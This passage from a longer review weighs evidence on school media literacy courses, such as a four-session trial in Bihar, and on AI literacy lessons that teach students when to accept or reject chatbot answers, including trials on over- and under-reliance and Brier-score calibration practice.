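Students in the Informed Health Choices trials had nine or ten lessons, while the Italian students watched one 19-minute video and the Swedish students played Bad News in a single class period. The longer courses did much better, but they also taught different things and used tests that followed the lessons closely, so length may not be the reason. The Bihar trial is a better guide to what a longer media literacy course can do, because it taught much the same material as the short lessons, including cognitive biases, tips and ways to check sources, and most of the claims in its test had not come up in class.

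### Four sessions in Bihar

Bihar is India's poorest state, and only 11.5% of the students in the trial owned a mobile phone. Amar and colleagues worked with Jeevika, a state government agency, whose staff visited families in 583 villages and offered their teenagers a free course with an official certificate. About 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 signed up. The researchers randomly assigned villages to media literacy or English only after students had signed up, so keen students were equally likely to end up in either group.

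Classes met after school in 100 community libraries. Students had six hours of teaching, split into four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks. The first session covered what misinformation is and the harm it does, using Indian examples such as rumours about vaccines. The second covered confirmation bias and the biases of news organisations. In the third, students learned to judge sources, search for earlier uses of a picture and notice WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. In the last, they practised talking to relatives, with one student playing a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner and another playing the child who has to respond without being rude.

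Each session returned to earlier material. Students took home a summary sheet, and between sessions they wrote stories and discussed the topics with their families. The course used examples about health and was designed to avoid politics.

Interviewers questioned students at home in the weeks after the last session. About four months after the course, they phoned a random sample of 2,059 of these students and one parent of each. The table shows the media literacy group's lead over the English group, in standard deviations. A dash means no reported result.

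| Outcome | Soon after the course | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment, health claims | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Discernment, political news | – | 0.31 |
| Choosing which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Sharing true rather than false claims | 0.21 | – |
| Health preferences, such as relying less on traditional healers | 0.21 | – |
| Costly behaviour | no clear effect | – |
| Awareness of misinformation and biases | no clear effect | – |
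| Parents' discernment, health claims | – | 0.27 |

Memory alone does not explain the gain in discernment, because only two of the eight health claims in the first test had come up in class, and the result held without them. The political result is stronger evidence of transfer, because the stories went viral during India's 2024 general election, after the course had ended. After the earlier one-hour training in Bihar, BJP supporters became slightly worse at spotting false stories that favoured their party. This time the researchers found no consistent difference between supporters of different parties, although they had to estimate each family's party from interviews with local leaders.

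Parents may have learned from the summary sheets and the homework, some of which asked students to discuss the lessons at home. But the researchers detected a reliable effect on parents only for health claims.

The course did not clearly change what students were prepared to do. Students could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as a "truth ambassador" who would help the local government counter rumours in a crisis. Overall, students who took the course were no more likely to pick the newspaper or volunteer. Amar and colleagues report that the course affected boys but not girls, and suggest that local customs make it harder for girls to speak up. That's plausible, but the difference between boys and girls on these two measures was small enough to be due to chance. Most students also gave the most favourable answer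 to both questions, which left little room for improvement. Nobody tracked real behaviour, such as whether students got vaccinated.

Students who took the course also did no better than the others on questions about concepts such as confirmation bias, which they answered at least two months after the session on those concepts. They had become better at judging claims without remembering the theory, so a school that tested only the theory would have concluded that the course had failed.

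### Why suspicion did less harm than in Italy

Soon after the course, students in Bihar were slightly more doubtful of both true and false claims, like the Italian students who watched the inoculation video. But the two groups started with very different levels of belief. Among untaught students in Bihar, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites, and nearly all accepted the true claims, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The Italians accepted only 32% of valid posts and 23% of invalid ones.

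Suppose a lesson only makes students more suspicious, raising their bar for believing a claim by 0.3 SD in both Italy and Bihar. The table uses the Italian figures and, for Bihar, assumes that students start by accepting 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones. Half of the claims are true.

| Class | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, before | 95% | 55% | 70 |
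| Bihar, more suspicious | 91% | 43% | 74 |
| Italy, before | 32% | 23% | 54.5 |
| Italy, more suspicious | 22% | 15% | 53.6 |

Added suspicion helps the Bihar class, whose students believe too much, but hurts the Italian class because its students already doubt too much. The benefit also depends on how many false claims students meet. If 90 of the 100 claims were true, the same added suspicion would lower the Bihar class's score from 90 to 88. Amar and colleagues consider some extra doubt acceptable in India because mainstream news there often spreads falsehoods too. During the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, for instance, Indian outlets presented video game footage as real combat.

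The example also raises a doubt about the trial's main result. In the Bihar class, the gap between students' acceptance of true and false claims widens from 40 to 48 points, although they have learned nothing about telling the two apart. A difference score would count the wider gap as better discernment.

The later survey makes it unlikely that suspicion explains the whole gain. In the example, belief in true claims falls by 0.18 SD and belief in false ones by 0.24 SD. Four months after the real course, belief in false health claims was 0.33 SD lower in the taught group, but belief in true ones was only 0.06 SD lower, a difference that could be due to chance. For political news, the figures were 0.31 and 0.01. The health result is less convincing than the political one, because even a suspicious student would probably accept that handwashing prevents infections. The later survey also reached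 only about a sixth as many students as the first, so it could have missed a small rise in suspicion. A signal detection analysis of the researchers' published data could settle how much of the gain came from better judgment.

Bihar may be the less common case, since the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people usually lean towards doubt. Before choosing a lesson, a teacher could find out which way a class leans by giving it 20 claims, half of them true. Students who accept nearly everything need practice in spotting falsehoods, while those who reject most true claims need practice in recognising good evidence and reliable sources. More warnings could make the second group's judgement worse. No trial described here has assigned lessons based on such a test, but the arithmetic is a good reason to try it.

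### One lesson or several

The researchers in the Bihar trial did not vary the number of sessions, so the trial does not show that four work better than one. When they compared students by attendance, they found no benefit from fewer than two sessions, and for most outcomes students needed three to benefit. But students chose whether to come back, and those who attended more sessions may have been more interested or had more support at home. Amar and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased.

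The earlier one-hour training in the same state had no clear effect on average. Its length could explain this, but its adult participants, its timing during an election or its test could explain it just as well.

At the Swedish school where students played Bad News, Nygren and Efimova also tested a single-lesson fact-checking workshop called News Evaluator. Students practised checking news with digital tools for about half an hour, and then their teacher led a discussion. An earlier study of the workshop had found a gain of 0.65 SD shortly afterwards. In this study, the share of the 182 workshop students who used tools such as Google or reverse image search when they judged a post had barely changed after three months, going from 12% to 13%, compared with 14% to 15% in the untaught group. The workshop students' trust in a true post rose by 0.31 SD more than the untaught group's, but the difference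 narrowly missed statistical significance, and their judgment of a false post did not clearly change.

Teachers at the school also taught lessons on misinformation within five subjects. In history, for example, students examined the online debate over whether the botanist Linnaeus was a racist. Compared with students who had none of these lessons, the 255 who had at least one changed their ratings by 0.04 SD on true news and −0.01 SD on false news. The margin of error was about 0.2 SD, so the lessons probably had at most a small lasting effect. But which classes took part depended on their timetables and willingness, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

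The next table compares teaching time with results measured at least two weeks later.

| Lesson | Teaching time | Who taught it | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's tips, United States | a few minutes | nobody, adults read them on a screen | a third of the gain left after about three weeks |
| Home training in Bihar, 2019 | up to 1 hour | interviewers | no clear effect after two weeks |
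| News Evaluator, Sweden | one lesson | students' own teachers | no clear effect after three months |
| Media literacy course, Bihar | 6 hours | specially recruited teachers | 0.26 SD after about four months |
| Informed Health Choices, secondary schools | 6 hours 40 minutes | students' own teachers | about 0.6 SD after a year |
| Informed Health Choices, Uganda, primary schools | 12 hours | students' own teachers | about 0.95 SD after a year |

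Longer courses generally did better, but the last two effects in the table are larger partly because the tests were so close to the lessons. A school therefore can't use the table to estimate how much it would gain from another hour. The results suggest that students can retain for months what they learn in a course of six hours or more, but there is no comparable evidence for a single lesson.

Spreading lessons out may matter as well as total time. Democratic Erosion describes a trial in Kenya in which about 9,000 people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, received one text message a day for five days. Some learned how misinformation manipulates emotions, some learned about misleading reasoning, and some learned both. All three courses improved discernment and made people less willing to share misinformation, and the effects were still present 7 to 11 weeks later. The researchers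 did not test the same content in a single message, so we don't know how much the daily repetition contributed. The trial does show that a course can have effects that last for weeks without hours of class time, at least among adults who already use the internet.

### Teachers, classmates and official backing

Public school teachers in Bihar are often overworked or absent, so Amar and colleagues did not use them. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, chose 50 teachers from 400 applicants and trained them for two days. These teachers included schoolteachers, journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and each kept the same classes throughout. A different organisation recruited the English teachers, who had different backgrounds and experience.

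Some of the gain may therefore be due to better teachers rather than better content. The content must have mattered too, because even a gifted English teacher would be very unlikely to have taught students about snake bites. It is less clear whether the same course would work with an ordinary teacher. The African trials are encouraging, because regular teachers with two or three days of training got large gains, though with a different course. A 2012 meta-analysis by Jeong and colleagues also found that the effects of media literacy lessons did not depend on who taught them.

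Who teaches the course affects its cost. Amar and colleagues estimate $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing public school teachers taught the lessons and start-up costs were left out. But the trial did not test that cheaper version, and the researchers had avoided using public school teachers because they doubted those teachers could deliver the course reliably.

Badrinathan, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the study's most important lesson was the value of official backing, which made parents want to send their children and led students to take the classes seriously. This may well be true, since many parents in both groups mentioned their trust in Jeevika when asked whether they would enrol their children again. But the English classes had the same backing, libraries and certificate, so comparing the two groups can't show how much any of these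 added to students' judgment.

The same goes for learning with classmates. The researchers think discussion and role play helped, but the English students also had role play and group exercises. A new study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy and should show more about which methods work best.

Official backing can also limit what a course covers. Because of their agreement with the government, the researchers left politics out of the lessons and could not ask students' families which party they supported. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University who was not involved in the study, considers school courses very promising. But he told the Review that governments may be hard to persuade to adopt them where politicians benefit from misinformation.

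### Lessons inside other subjects

Schools that can't find six free hours can put media literacy into lessons they already teach. IREX, an international education and development organisation, tried this with Ukraine's education ministry in its Learn to Discern programme. According to IREX's *Evaluation of Students' Ability to Detect Misinformation*, teachers in 50 schools added the material to grade 8 and 9 lessons in history, art, culture, and Ukrainian language and literature.

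After one semester, the students were 18% better than a control group at identifying fake news stories and 16% better at telling facts from opinions. They knew 14% more about the news industry and were twice as likely to detect hate speech.

These results are promising, but hard to compare with those of other trials. An 18% improvement could mean that the share of stories students judged correctly rose from 40% to 47%, or from 40% to 58%. Students may also score better on fake stories because they have become more suspicious of all stories. IREX was evaluating a programme it had helped to run, and tested students at the end of the semester rather than months later.

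Teachers in Ukraine could return to the same skills in several subjects over a whole semester, while a class at the Swedish school might get only one lesson on misinformation, in its history course. That could explain why the Ukrainian students improved and the Swedish ones didn't, although the Swedish researchers also tested for a lasting effect, which is harder to achieve.

### Why the reviews disagree

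Jeong and colleagues pooled 51 media literacy programmes and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, with larger effects in programmes that had more sessions. In *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), Huang and colleagues pooled 49 newer experiments with 81,155 participants. They found an average effect of 0.60 SD and a similar advantage for multiple sessions.

Democratic Erosion's review of nine trials in poorer countries found no advantage for intensive programmes. But it classed only two of the nine as intensive, and one of these was the one-hour training in Bihar. The other two reviews would count a one-hour lesson as a single session, so the three reviews disagree less than they seem to.

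Programmes with more sessions did better in these reviews, but the extra sessions may not be the reason. Researchers did not randomly assign programme length, and longer programmes may also have had keener teachers, more motivated students or tests that matched the lessons more closely.

Jeong and colleagues also found that programmes with more components were less effective. In the Kenyan trial, the course on emotions alone did better than the one that combined emotions and reasoning. Wineburg's group also cut the number of strategies in its lessons. But the Bihar course worked despite covering a lot of material, perhaps because each session repeated earlier material. Additional time probably helps most when students use it to practise a few skills.

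The average effects deserve even more caution. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 0.76 SD in discernment, more than twice the gain from the whole Bihar course. A typical lesson, which is often short, is unlikely to do that much better.

Publication bias could produce such a figure. Suppose many researchers test a lesson whose true effect is 0.1 SD, each comparing 30 students who were taught it with 30 who weren't. By luck, about one trial in 17 will find a statistically significant gain. If journals publish only these trials, the published effects will average about 0.6 SD, six times the true effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that studies of health literacy programmes without significant results have stayed unpublished. Droog and colleagues found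 that only 22 of the 80 media literacy experiments they checked had been registered in advance, a step that makes unpublished results easier to trace.

Small trials can also dominate an average. For example, if one trial with 10,000 students found an effect of 0.1 SD and five trials with 60 students each found 0.8 SD, the average would be 0.12 SD counting every student equally, but 0.68 SD counting every trial equally. When results vary a lot between trials, the usual methods of pooling come closer to counting trials equally.

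Some reviews measure outcomes that can improve without better judgment. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined 33 studies of how people assess fake news and found an effect of 0.53 SD, with games having the largest effect. But that gain could reflect general suspicion, as in the Canadian tests of the game Bad News.

Other reviews mix very different outcomes. In *Fostering Media Literacy*, d'Haenens, Vissenberg and colleagues (2025) collected 678 effects from 119 studies, including effects on body image, attitudes to smoking and programming skills. They classed 43% of these effects as non-significant. For media literacy and digital skills among 12- to 17-year-olds, 79 of 141 effects were absent or harmful, compared with 12 of 44 among younger children. These counts are a reason not to expect every course to work in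 secondary schools, but they can't separate lessons that failed from trials that were too small to detect an effect.

Reviews that try to separate better judgment from greater suspicion also conflict. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Overall, media literacy training and inoculation made people more likely to call any item false, without helping them tell true from false. Simchon and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, write that it is not yet clear how effective such lessons are. They describe a similar analysis that included only 13 experiments as of June 2025. Four of the 13 tested media literacy, all with adults in the United States or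 India.

Paying people was the one thing the review of 30 experiments found to improve judgment without adding suspicion. This suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort rather than lack of skill. A school course can give students reasons to try, such as a certificate or a teacher who will ask about their homework, while a video on a website usually can't. The Bihar trial can't test this explanation, because the English students were working for a certificate too.

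These averages are a poor guide to what a school can expect, because most of the studies behind them did not take place in classrooms. Only 12 of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed used student samples. The Bihar and African trials are better evidence of what lessons in school can achieve than an average that includes many adults recruited online.

### One-hour workshops on AI

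The nearest evidence, from single lessons on news, suggests that the single AI workshop many schools will be tempted to run would leave students little better at judging chatbot answers a few months later. This is an inference, because no trial described here has compared one AI lesson with several. An hour may still be enough to teach a simple fact, such as that a chatbot can invent a reference.

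*Effect of Media Courses on Media Competence* (Arni, 2026) describes a registered Swiss trial of a half-day workshop, planned to run from October 2026 to September 2028 with about 60 classes in grades 7 to 9. The workshop covers online addiction, violence, influencers, sexual content, real and fake news, and the fear of missing out. The trial will show little about judgment because its main outcomes are attitudes, media use and well-being. It is also small for the effect the researchers expect, 0.28 SD, since they calculate that they can reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 SD or more.

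An AI workshop with a similar programme might cover invented facts, fake videos, privacy, bias and cheating in one morning. The evidence on components suggests choosing one or two skills instead, such as opening the source behind a chatbot's answer, and coming back to them several times. A school with four hours could teach one hour every few weeks and set practice in between. Practice between sessions may be easier with AI than it was with misinformation in Bihar, where few students had a phone. Many students already use chatbots for homework, so they could check an answer and bring it to the next session.

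Before the first session, the teacher could show students a mix of correct and incorrect chatbot answers and ask which ones they would accept. If they accept nearly all of them, they are in the same position as the students in Bihar, and a warning may help even if it adds some suspicion. If they already reject many correct answers, they need to learn when they can trust a chatbot. The teacher could repeat the exercise with new answers a few months after the last session to see whether any effect has lasted.

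## Explaining how chatbots work and fail

In a common first lesson on AI, the teacher explains that a chatbot produces text by predicting the next word, then shows the class an AI tool making a ridiculous mistake, expecting students to be more careful afterwards. AP's August 2026 report *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* describes teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, learning to do this. Their instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and the teachers gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration as a way to stop children trusting these tools too much. The district's own course for students shows how a chatbot can invent studies for a research paper. In Utah, the AI training that more than 7,000 teachers had in a year also starts with how AI works and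 covers its tendency to make things up.

The theory behind such lessons is that people can't judge when to rely on a machine unless they know roughly what it does. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) make this case in detail in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, but they propose a way of teaching without testing it. Comparisons between people who know more and less about AI give the theory mixed support, and only an experiment can show what a lesson does. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. But in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found that 246 people who solved 20 logic problems with the help of AI overestimated their scores by an average of four points. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the participants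 who knew more about AI overestimated their scores the most.

### A four-minute text in Estonia

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) report such an experiment with students in their final year of school in Estonia. Ten of the 72 schools they invited took part. They randomly assigned students to read either a full text about ChatGPT or only its introduction, and analysed the answers of 36 students.

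The introduction described what ChatGPT is good at. The full text went on to explain that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next word, and gave advice on wording requests. It then listed ChatGPT's weaknesses and illustrated them with seven screenshots of failures. In one, ChatGPT described the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as an Olympic wrestler. The text ended with tips, such as checking facts against other sources. Students took an average of 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction.

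All the students then tried to solve eight puzzles from a mathematics contest for seventh- and eighth-graders. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The researchers chose wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. For example, in a puzzle about four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, the solution at one point gave someone's age as 6. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, picked one of four others.

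| | Taught students (19) | Untaught students (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Correct answers rejected (under-reliance) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |

The only clear effect of the text was to make students reject more correct answers. This increase in under-reliance was statistically significant, while the small difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance.

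A result from 36 students is too uncertain to call "clear". The taught students rejected 28 correct answers. At the untaught students' rate, they would have rejected about 14 or 15, so the finding depends on 13 or 14 decisions. The margin of error runs from 2 to 33 percentage points for the increase in under-reliance, and from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13 for over-reliance. The text may therefore have helped students quite a lot with wrong answers without the trial detecting it.

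The researchers also left out five students for reading the full text in under 30 seconds. They removed no one from the other group for skimming, which weakens the random assignment.

Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They considered a general aversion to ChatGPT, like the general suspicion that the inoculation video caused in Italy, but thought this should have reduced over-reliance as well. However, the trial is too small to rule out a general aversion. If the text had only made students less willing to accept answers, right or wrong, by enough to produce the extra rejections of correct ones, they would have accepted about 35% of the wrong answers, according to the signal detection method described earlier. They accepted 48.7%, but the margin of error includes 35%.

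The design of the test may also have contributed. A student who turned down a correct answer from ChatGPT because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself counted as under-relying. She then could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options.

Spotting a wrong answer did not help the students much either. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

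### What the extra doubt would cost

Half of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than a student would normally see on easy homework. The next table applies the students' rates to 100 answers from each of two chatbots, one right half the time and the other 95% of the time. A good choice means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Good choices, chatbot right 50% of the time | Good choices, chatbot right 95% of the time |
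|---|---|---|
| Taught students | 57 | 63 |
| Untaught students | 62.5 | 79 |
| A student who accepts everything | 50 | 95 |

With the better chatbot, taught students reject 35 of the 95 correct answers, while untaught students reject 18. Taught students also accept fewer wrong answers, but only by about a third of an answer on average, because there are just five wrong answers to catch. For the text to be worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 47 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That might be true of questions about medicine doses, but it is hardly true of homework questions.

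At these rates, taught students would make more good choices than untaught ones only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 71% of the time.

All of this assumes that students accept and reject answers at the same rates whichever chatbot they use, but they would probably notice that one chatbot is nearly always right and start to trust it more. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomized experiments in which a system's accuracy affected people's trust in it. The real gap between the groups could therefore be smaller than 16 points. But students can adjust only if they find out which answers were right, and outside a marked test they often don't.

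### Short lessons with better results

Earlier experiments with short texts were more encouraging. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), a short text warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru report that this warning significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

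The Estonian trial doesn't contradict these results, because a fall in over-reliance of up to 27 points would fit its data. But the texts might really have had different effects. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know. Another difference is that Morrill and Noetel tested university students.

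The content of the warning may matter more. Chiang and Yin's text described a condition under which the system does worse, so readers had a reason to doubt some answers more than others. The Estonian text warned that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable, and that it can explain quantum physics and then fail a simple logic problem. This was fair for ChatGPT in 2024, but it didn't help students decide which of eight solutions to reject, and those who took it seriously could only doubt all of them a little more. The text also suggested asking ChatGPT the same question again and looking up facts, but students had only a screenshot and couldn't easily look up the answer to a logic puzzle.

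A larger experiment with adults supports the idea that an explanation helps people with certain kinds of answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 604 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. One explained how language models generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

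The videos made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the chatbot overall, with agreement at about 75% in every group. But people who had seen the video about the mechanism agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They still agreed with 87% of the consistent ones. This is a more useful reaction than the one in Estonia, because the extra doubt was about answers that visibly contradicted themselves.

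Distrusting self-contradictory answers would not have improved people's scores in this test, because Chen and colleagues made those answers right as often as wrong. In everyday use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of a mistake. The video also did not help people spot answers that were wrong but consistent, which are much harder to catch.

Seeing a chatbot make mistakes can also help. *O impacto do ChatGPT na confiança no aconselhamento da IA*, a set of studies from Portugal, found that people who saw ChatGPT err trusted it less and checked its information more afterwards. Experience with ChatGPT also made people better at telling its correct and incorrect advice apart. The Estonian text illustrated only failures, whereas people who use a chatbot also see it succeed.

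### A longer lesson on invented facts

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations, which are false information that a language model makes up. They taught it in June 2025 as part of a three-week summer course for high school students and studied 19 of the 30 who attended. The study had no untaught group for comparison.

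Students learned that a model has no information about events after its training data ends, unless it can search the web. They also learned why predicting likely words can produce a reference that looks real but doesn't exist, and why models tend to agree with the user. The lesson ended with ways to check answers against other sources, such as a web search.

Before and after the lesson, students did two tasks on a website that recorded how they used a chatbot. One was to answer questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The other was to find ten links to support one side of a debate.

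In the first task, students went straight to the provided chatbot for 42% of the questions before the lesson, and its answers were wrong 71% of the time. Afterwards, they did so for only 16%, and used web searches or chatbots with web access more often. Eight of the nine students who had made at least one mistake before the lesson made none afterwards. However, the second test had two questions instead of four, which made a perfect score easier to get.

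Results on the second task changed much less. Before the lesson, seven students handed in links that didn't exist, and four did so afterwards. Three of those four had just checked their answers in the current events task, so they knew how to check.

Students' knowledge of the two problems had improved about equally. After the lesson, 16 of the 19 could describe the limit on a model's knowledge of recent events, up from one, and 18 could describe how it comes to invent references, up from three. Lack of understanding therefore doesn't explain why they were less careful with the links. Li and colleagues suggest the reason was effort, because opening ten links is tedious, while a web search for a fact is as quick as asking the chatbot. Students had also learned right away which of their first answers about current events were wrong, and one who switched to Google explained, "Last time, LLM lied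 to me." They got no such feedback on their links.

The chatbot's wording also made a difference. Before the lesson, students checked another source for 3 of the 16 answers it gave without reservation and for 3 of the 4 in which it recommended checking. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a reminder at the right moment may achieve some of what schools expect from a lesson.

All 19 students had agreed before the lesson that language models can produce false information. In Estonia, the taught students also didn't report learning clearly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the untaught ones, perhaps because they had already heard about them. A lesson that mainly teaches that chatbots make mistakes may repeat what most teenagers already know. The students in the summer course benefited more from learning which questions a chatbot without web access can't answer, and what to use instead.

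The study can't show whether the lesson made students too suspicious of chatbots. The researchers chose tasks on which chatbots were likely to fail, so avoiding the chatbot was nearly always the right decision. They also tested students immediately after the lesson, and students who sign up for a summer course on AI are probably keener than most.

### Building a chatbot

Some lessons have students build their own chatbot to show them how its maker's choices affect its answers. Such lessons are still unusual. Haritz and colleagues describe a review of 126 school activities on machine learning in which open-ended creation tasks appeared only twice.

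Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, ran workshops with 115 children aged 8 to 18. The children wrote rules for their chatbots and set sliders for traits such as how confident the chatbot should sound and how openly it should explain its limits. They then tested the chatbots, swapped them with classmates and revised them.

The older students rated their understanding of AI and of hallucinations higher after the workshop. As in Ignat's Romanian course, the higher ratings may reflect students learning what to say about themselves. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether students got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

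The chatbots that students built are more informative. Of 34 hobby chatbots made by 10- to 13-year-olds, ten were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student turned such a chatbot's confidence "way up" because it had to sound sure even when it was wrong. A student who has done this has seen that a confident tone is a setting that doesn't indicate accuracy, which many chatbot users still need to learn. But another student considered two chatbots trustworthy because both worked as intended, although one was intended to give wrong answers. The younger groups also set their chatbots to sound more confident than the high school students set theirs.

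The workshops may also have taught students, wrongly, that a chatbot will answer correctly if its instructions are good enough. To make sure that students saw some hallucinations, Ozturk and colleagues had the software secretly replace some correct replies with wrong ones. It did this only when a student's instructions were vague or incoherent, and stopped once they had improved. Clear instructions do help, but a real chatbot can still give false information when the request is clear.

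Earlier lessons of this kind also changed children's attitudes. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Druga and Ko in which children trained their own machine learning models and became more sceptical about what devices can do. The children also came to see the programmers, rather than the machine, as responsible for its behaviour. Seeing programmers as responsible seems clearly useful. Whether more scepticism is useful depends on how much the children believed before, as it did with news in Bihar and Italy.

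Explaining to students how a chatbot works, or having them build one, gives them little practice in judging its answers. In a French trial led by Clerc (2026), described in the next section, students practised judging answers and got better at it.

### Error rates and outdated examples

Errors are far more common in all these lessons and tests than in most everyday use. Half of the chatbot answers were wrong in the Estonian test and in the American video experiment, as were 71% in the first task of the summer course. This is reasonable, because if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a class has to judge about 100 answers to see five wrong ones, which would take more time than teachers are likely to have.

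But students also use the examples to judge how often a chatbot is wrong. A class that has seen seven failures and no successes has no reason to guess that the error rate is 5%, and may treat a reliable tool as unreliable. The earlier table shows how much harm that can do. Teachers can still use plenty of errors for practice if they tell students that they chose those examples on purpose, and roughly how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong.

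A class can estimate a chatbot's error rate by giving it 20 questions from the class's own homework and marking the answers. If one answer is wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. Several classes could pool their questions to get a better estimate. They should estimate the rate for each subject separately, because a chatbot that is excellent at algebra may be poor at local history.

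The estimate will also go out of date, and so will any list of failures. Chatbots were once notorious for lacking information about recent events. Li and colleagues mention a report that Meta's chatbot named the wrong US president after the 2024 election. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers can avoid this mistake, and even the software Ozturk and colleagues made for the older students in their 2026 study has a web search option. Students who have learned that chatbots have no recent information will reject many good answers about this week's news. The warning still applies when a chatbot has no web access, so students need to be able to tell whether a chatbot has searched.

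Simple reasoning is another example. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 article about chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Leading models now count the letters correctly and solve far harder problems than the puzzles ChatGPT got wrong in Estonia. The Estonian text told students that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple mathematics and logic, and anyone who still remembers that as a rule will doubt many correct solutions.

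Some striking failures still occur, such as the garbled map in Charleston, which dates from July 2026. But a tool that misspells country names in a picture may well describe the same countries correctly in writing, so the map is weak evidence of whether a student can trust a chatbot's geography answers. A teacher who uses the map could also ask the same tool to describe in writing where Mali is and which countries border it, and let the class compare the description with the map.

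It's also worth retrying every prompt that produced a failure on the morning of the lesson. If the chatbot now answers correctly, the teacher can show the old and new answers side by side, which teaches students that their knowledge of a chatbot's weaknesses also needs regular checking.

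## Practising when to accept a chatbot's answer

A class that has measured a chatbot's error rate knows roughly how many of the chatbot's next 20 answers will be wrong, but not which ones. Students can practise telling right answers from wrong ones by judging many answers and finding out each time whether they judged correctly. Experiments with adults suggest that this practice can work quickly. There is less evidence from classrooms, and the best school study so far seems not to have told students whether their judgements were correct.

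### One round of practice

Suppose a teacher plans to ask a chatbot about the history of the town. Before anyone sees the answer, each student writes down how likely they think it is to be right. Students then read the answer and estimate again, perhaps lower if it contradicts itself or mentions a street that doesn't exist. Next they decide whether to accept the answer, reject it, or question it by asking a follow-up or opening a source. Finally, the teacher gives the correct answer, and students write it next to their estimates.

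The last step lets students correct their confidence. A student might be 90% sure of every answer the chatbot gives. After 20 rounds, her notes show that it got all ten algebra questions right but only five of the ten history questions. Without these results, she would have no reason to treat the two subjects differently.

A teacher can score the estimates with the Brier score, a rule that a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts:

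penalty = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the chatbot was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows the penalty for four ways of predicting whether those 20 answers were right, where a lower penalty is better.

| Confidence before each answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 90% for everything | 0.21 |
| 75% for everything | 0.19 |
| 95% for algebra, 50% for history | 0.13 |
| 10% for everything | 0.61 |

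If a chatbot is right 75% of the time, a student who gives every answer a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but gains little. She gains much more by learning where the chatbot makes errors. A student who doubts every answer scores worst of all, so the score also reveals general suspicion.

### What adults learn from feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 adults each judge 50 answers from an AI system in about nine minutes. Each time, participants watched coloured dots move for a second. They then saw which colour the AI had judged more common, along with a confidence score, said whether the AI was correct, and immediately found out if it was. The animation always contained equal numbers of each colour, so nobody could check the answer by looking. Participants could beat chance only by learning from the feedback how the confidence score related to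 the AI's accuracy.

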